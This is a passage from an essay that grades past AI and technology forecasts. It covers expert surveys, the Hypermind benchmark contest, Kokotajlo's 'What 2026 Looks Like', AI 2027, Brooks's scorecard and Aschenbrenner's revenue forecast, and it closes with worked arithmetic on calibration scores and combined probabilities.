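The same researchers were too cautious about language. They expected AI to write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade by about 2026, but ChatGPT and its successors did so by 2023. They expected AI to write simple algorithms in Python by 2024, but coding assistants could do that in 2021. Their largest error was about the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for American and Canadian students. Their median forecast for when AI would match the best entrants was around 2050. In November 2025 the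 Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, well above the best student's 90.

Professional forecasters did no better on mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid the company Hypermind to run a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best score was then 6.9%.

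| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Hypermind's forecasters expected MATH scores to reach 52% by 2025, and models almost reached that level in the first year. The forecasters overestimated progress on only one benchmark, which measured robustness, or how well a system handles input designed to fool it. One result is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the failed forecasts about self-driving cars, where rare and awkward situations are also the hard part.

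In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts put the chance at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. The institute's more recent panel may also be underestimating progress in software. Its experts forecast how much the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, would grow in 2026. By early May, METR had already measured more than four-fifths of the growth that the median expert expected for the whole year.

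By contrast, individual enthusiasts tend to predict faster progress than occurs. *2025 in AI predictions* checks a forecast that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best result was 37.2%. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude wrote just over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, which is probably ahead of other companies in using AI.

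OpenAI met its target of building an AI research intern by September 2026, at least by its own measurements. It had set the target less than a year ahead and had wide freedom to decide what counted as meeting it.

### A scenario for 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026 in some detail, and is one of the few five-year forecasts about language models that can now be checked. Collier (2026) calls it "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

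*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded the claims for the first three years. The summary row in its table has small addition errors, so the totals here are sums of the yearly figures.

| Year described | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

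The share of correct claims was lower for later years, which is consistent with the study by Fye and colleagues. The record is still very good, because many of the claims were far from obvious in 2021.

Here are some of the main claims, including several for the last two years.

| Claim | For | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China fight over chips with export controls | 2024 | The US imposed broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them later | Right |
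| Chatbots have already won most of their users, so growth slows | 2024 | ChatGPT went from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024 | Wrong, too slow |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 | Too slow |
| Developers care less about size and more about letting models work longer before they answer | 2025 | OpenAI released o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024 | Right |
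| AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks | 2026 | Coding agents do; personal assistants still ask before most risky actions | Mostly right |
| Users download AI friends that play video games with them | 2026 | Companion chatbots are popular, but few play games | Mostly wrong |
| The new products have not sped up world economic growth | 2026 | No clear acceleration so far | Right |

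Kokotajlo was most accurate about the technology's capabilities and how developers would build it. His clearest mistake about adoption was underestimating it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has fared less well so far. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment by the same team, puts progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the forecast pace but finds most of the descriptive claims on schedule. At that pace, a development forecast for two years after publication would take about three. One miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, where the scenario forecast a score of 85% by the middle of 2025 and the best models reached about 75%.

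The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing an unflattering number. Its scenario is unusually detailed, but its dates are still open to argument. On the project's blog, readers discussed whether the scenario had models learning while in use by the end of 2025, and the reply was that it puts this in early 2027. Another reader asked when two of the scenario's fictional models were supposed to come out, because a widely shared graph seemed to disagree with the text.

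Graders can also disagree about the same forecast. "Situational Awareness", a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026. In March 2026 the best figure was $60 billion, and *How did Leopold do?* called this his clearest miss. After a reader objected that an error of less than a factor of two was not so bad, the grader softened the wording. A later scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026), instead chose the claim that open-source models would fade as the clearest miss.

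### Brooks's scorecard and Gates after three years

Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. After eight years, he judged that they had held up well but were "a little too optimistic", although many readers had thought him very pessimistic.

Brooks wrote that electric cars would reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027. After three quarters of 2025, their share for the year was still under 8.5%. He also thought that from 2025 on, a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door. He knows of no such demonstration and now expects no system of this kind to be deployed this decade.

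Most of Brooks's predictions have the form "no earlier than", which makes a good record easier to achieve. A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is wrong only if it happens sooner, so it is strictly correct even if the event never happens. Brooks is stricter with himself than that wording requires, since he counts long delays as a sign that he was too optimistic. His scorecard is still a better test of whether he was too pessimistic than of whether he could predict the right year.

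Brooks's forecasts faced one serious challenge. He had predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025, he wrote, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this. He did not mark himself wrong, because people help the cars remotely and the choice of stopping places is still limited. He was about eight years too pessimistic for a passenger who only wants a ride, but the remote help matters a great deal to a company that hoped to save on staff.

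He also judges his forecast about conversational agents strictly. He had thought that an agent with long-term context might be in use by 2025, and now calls this too optimistic because language models lack a proper memory for past events. Many users of assistants that keep notes between conversations would probably say the forecast was correct.

The growth in SpaceX's rocket launches surprised him most. The Falcon 9 had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later, an increase of about 38% a year. Physical machines can spread quickly when the design already works and one company controls production, launches and much of the demand.

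Gates's five-year forecast about assistants is now three years old and can fairly be called half right so far. His claim that anyone online will be able to have one is close to true for American adults, who can use Muse for free, and it will probably come true elsewhere. His claim that people won't need different apps for different tasks is behind schedule. An assistant can search, compare and prepare across many apps, but shops can block it, and the user still approves most purchases.

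Whether Suleyman's forecast that "everybody" will have an assistant by September 2028 comes true depends on what counts as an assistant. About 800 million people a week were already using ChatGPT in October 2025, and they count toward the forecast if any chatbot qualifies. If an assistant has to act on a person's behalf, as the new products do, the forecast looks unachievable.

### Whether forecasts run slow on tests and fast on everything else

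Panels of experts and forecasters underestimated language models on most of the tests described here, sometimes by decades. The exceptions, such as *AI 2027*, come mainly from people who already expected very fast progress. This is a reason for some suspicion when a broad panel forecasts that a test score will rise slowly, or when an enthusiast forecasts that it will rise very fast.

Forecasts about physical work were much more consistently too optimistic. Cars, laundry and parcel delivery all took longer than people with relevant expertise expected, and Brooks was too optimistic about robots even though he had set out to correct the hype. But all of these forecasts predate language models that could control robots. Robots have since improved quickly in the BEHAVIOR household tests, so a forecaster who assumes the same delays could now be too pessimistic.

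The pattern only partly holds for adoption. Kokotajlo underestimated the growth in chatbot use, while Hinton overestimated adoption in hospitals and Aschenbrenner overestimated revenue. This is partly because the forecasts required different amounts of autonomy. Millions of people can start using a chatbot without having to trust it, because they read its answers before acting on them. Hinton's advice and the executives' promises depended on machines that could work without a person.

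This explanation fits revenue forecasts less well. Aschenbrenner's forecast of $100 billion in revenue didn't depend on models working unattended, and the industry may still reach that figure within about a year of his date. A delay of that length matters much more to an investor than to someone asking whether the general direction was right.

### Forgotten forecasts and vague ones

All of these comparisons depend on which forecasts people remember. People remember Hinton's remark because it failed so visibly, and they grade Kokotajlo's essay because it did so well. Muehlhauser complains that arguments about forecasting usually consist of believers listing successes and doubters listing failures.

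If enough people make predictions, one of them can do impressively well by chance. If 200 people each made ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin, each would have about a 1.1% chance of getting at least nine right, but there would be an 88% chance that at least one of them did. Kokotajlo's essay made dozens of claims that were much harder to get right than a coin toss, so luck is a poor explanation for his record, though it could account for part of it. The comparison also leaves out the scenarios that other people wrote in 2021 and nobody reread.

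Futurists can also avoid a bad score by never being specific. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu scored the records of well-known futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, but he could not score John Naisbitt because Naisbitt's predictions were too vague.

Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines. By 2000 a computer had beaten the world chess champion and robots welded cars, so graders could disagree about whether the forecast was right or absurd. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was slightly wrong but much more useful, because it is easy to check against the true figure of about 370.

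The forecast that "AI will do scientific research" is closer to the 1964 forecast, and people will have to agree on what it meant before they can score it in 2031.

### What a probability of 70% commits a forecaster to

A single probabilistic forecast can rarely be proved wrong, because events given a 70% chance should still fail to happen about three times in ten. Testing a forecaster's probabilities requires many forecasts. She is calibrated if about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen, about 20% of those she gives 20%, and so on.

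A common way to measure this is to group forecasts by their stated probability. For group k, let nₖ be the number of forecasts, pₖ the stated probability and fₖ the share that came true. With N forecasts in total:

calibration score = [n₁(p₁ − f₁)² + n₂(p₂ − f₂)² + …] / N

A lower calibration score is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts at 70%, of which four come true, and ten at 20%, of which two come true. The first group adds 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, the second adds nothing, and the score is 0.9 / 20 = 0.045. Muehlhauser explains that in Tetlock's work, a score of 0.01 means that stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about ten percentage points on average.

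Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but can't tell how the next one will land. To be useful, forecasters also have to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

Judging calibration takes many forecasts. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster chose five tasks that they thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect four successes in the first group and one in the second, but would still have a 26% chance of seeing three or fewer in the first group if the outcomes are independent. The forecaster scored the list in August with a lot of help from two AI models, Fable and Sol, which may have misjudged what models can do.

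Most of the forecasts by technologists and companies can't be scored this way. Gates, Suleyman and OpenAI gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they meant 55% or 95%.

### Four claims at once

The forecast that language models will do all four jobs within five years is really four claims, and it comes true only if all of them do. Suppose each has a 70% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all four is

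0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

So a forecaster can think each claim likely and should still bet three to one against the whole.

The four claims are not independent, because they share causes. If models make far fewer rare errors, that helps with all four jobs, and if progress stalls, all four suffer. Suppose there is a 75% chance that reliability improves greatly. In that case each claim has a 90% chance, and otherwise each has only 10%. The chance of any single claim is still 70% (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), but the chance of all four is now

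0.75 × 0.9⁴ + 0.25 × 0.1⁴ = 0.49

Shared causes double the chance that all four forecasts come true, though that chance can never be higher than the chance of the least likely one. They also raise the chance that none comes true from under 1% to about 16%.

Forecasts rarely give all four jobs the same odds. If the robot forecast has a 20% chance of coming true, the combined forecast has at most a 20% chance, however likely the other three are.

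A detailed scenario has the same problem on a larger scale. If it makes 35 independent claims, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is about 2.5%. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that *AI 2027* follows one path and assigns no probabilities to the alternatives. He is right that readers can't get the odds of the whole from a vivid story. Such a story is still worth writing because people can grade it claim by claim, as they did with Kokotajlo's.

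Forecasting models that multiply several quantities have a related weakness, because one bad input can spoil the result. A comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of two earlier models, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. According to the review, the models were close on computing spending and prices, but they assumed that better algorithms would add 30% a year to what a given amount of computing could achieve, when the true figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies the total by 3.7 and 200% growth multiplies it by 243, so this error alone would make a forecast wrong by a factor of about 65.
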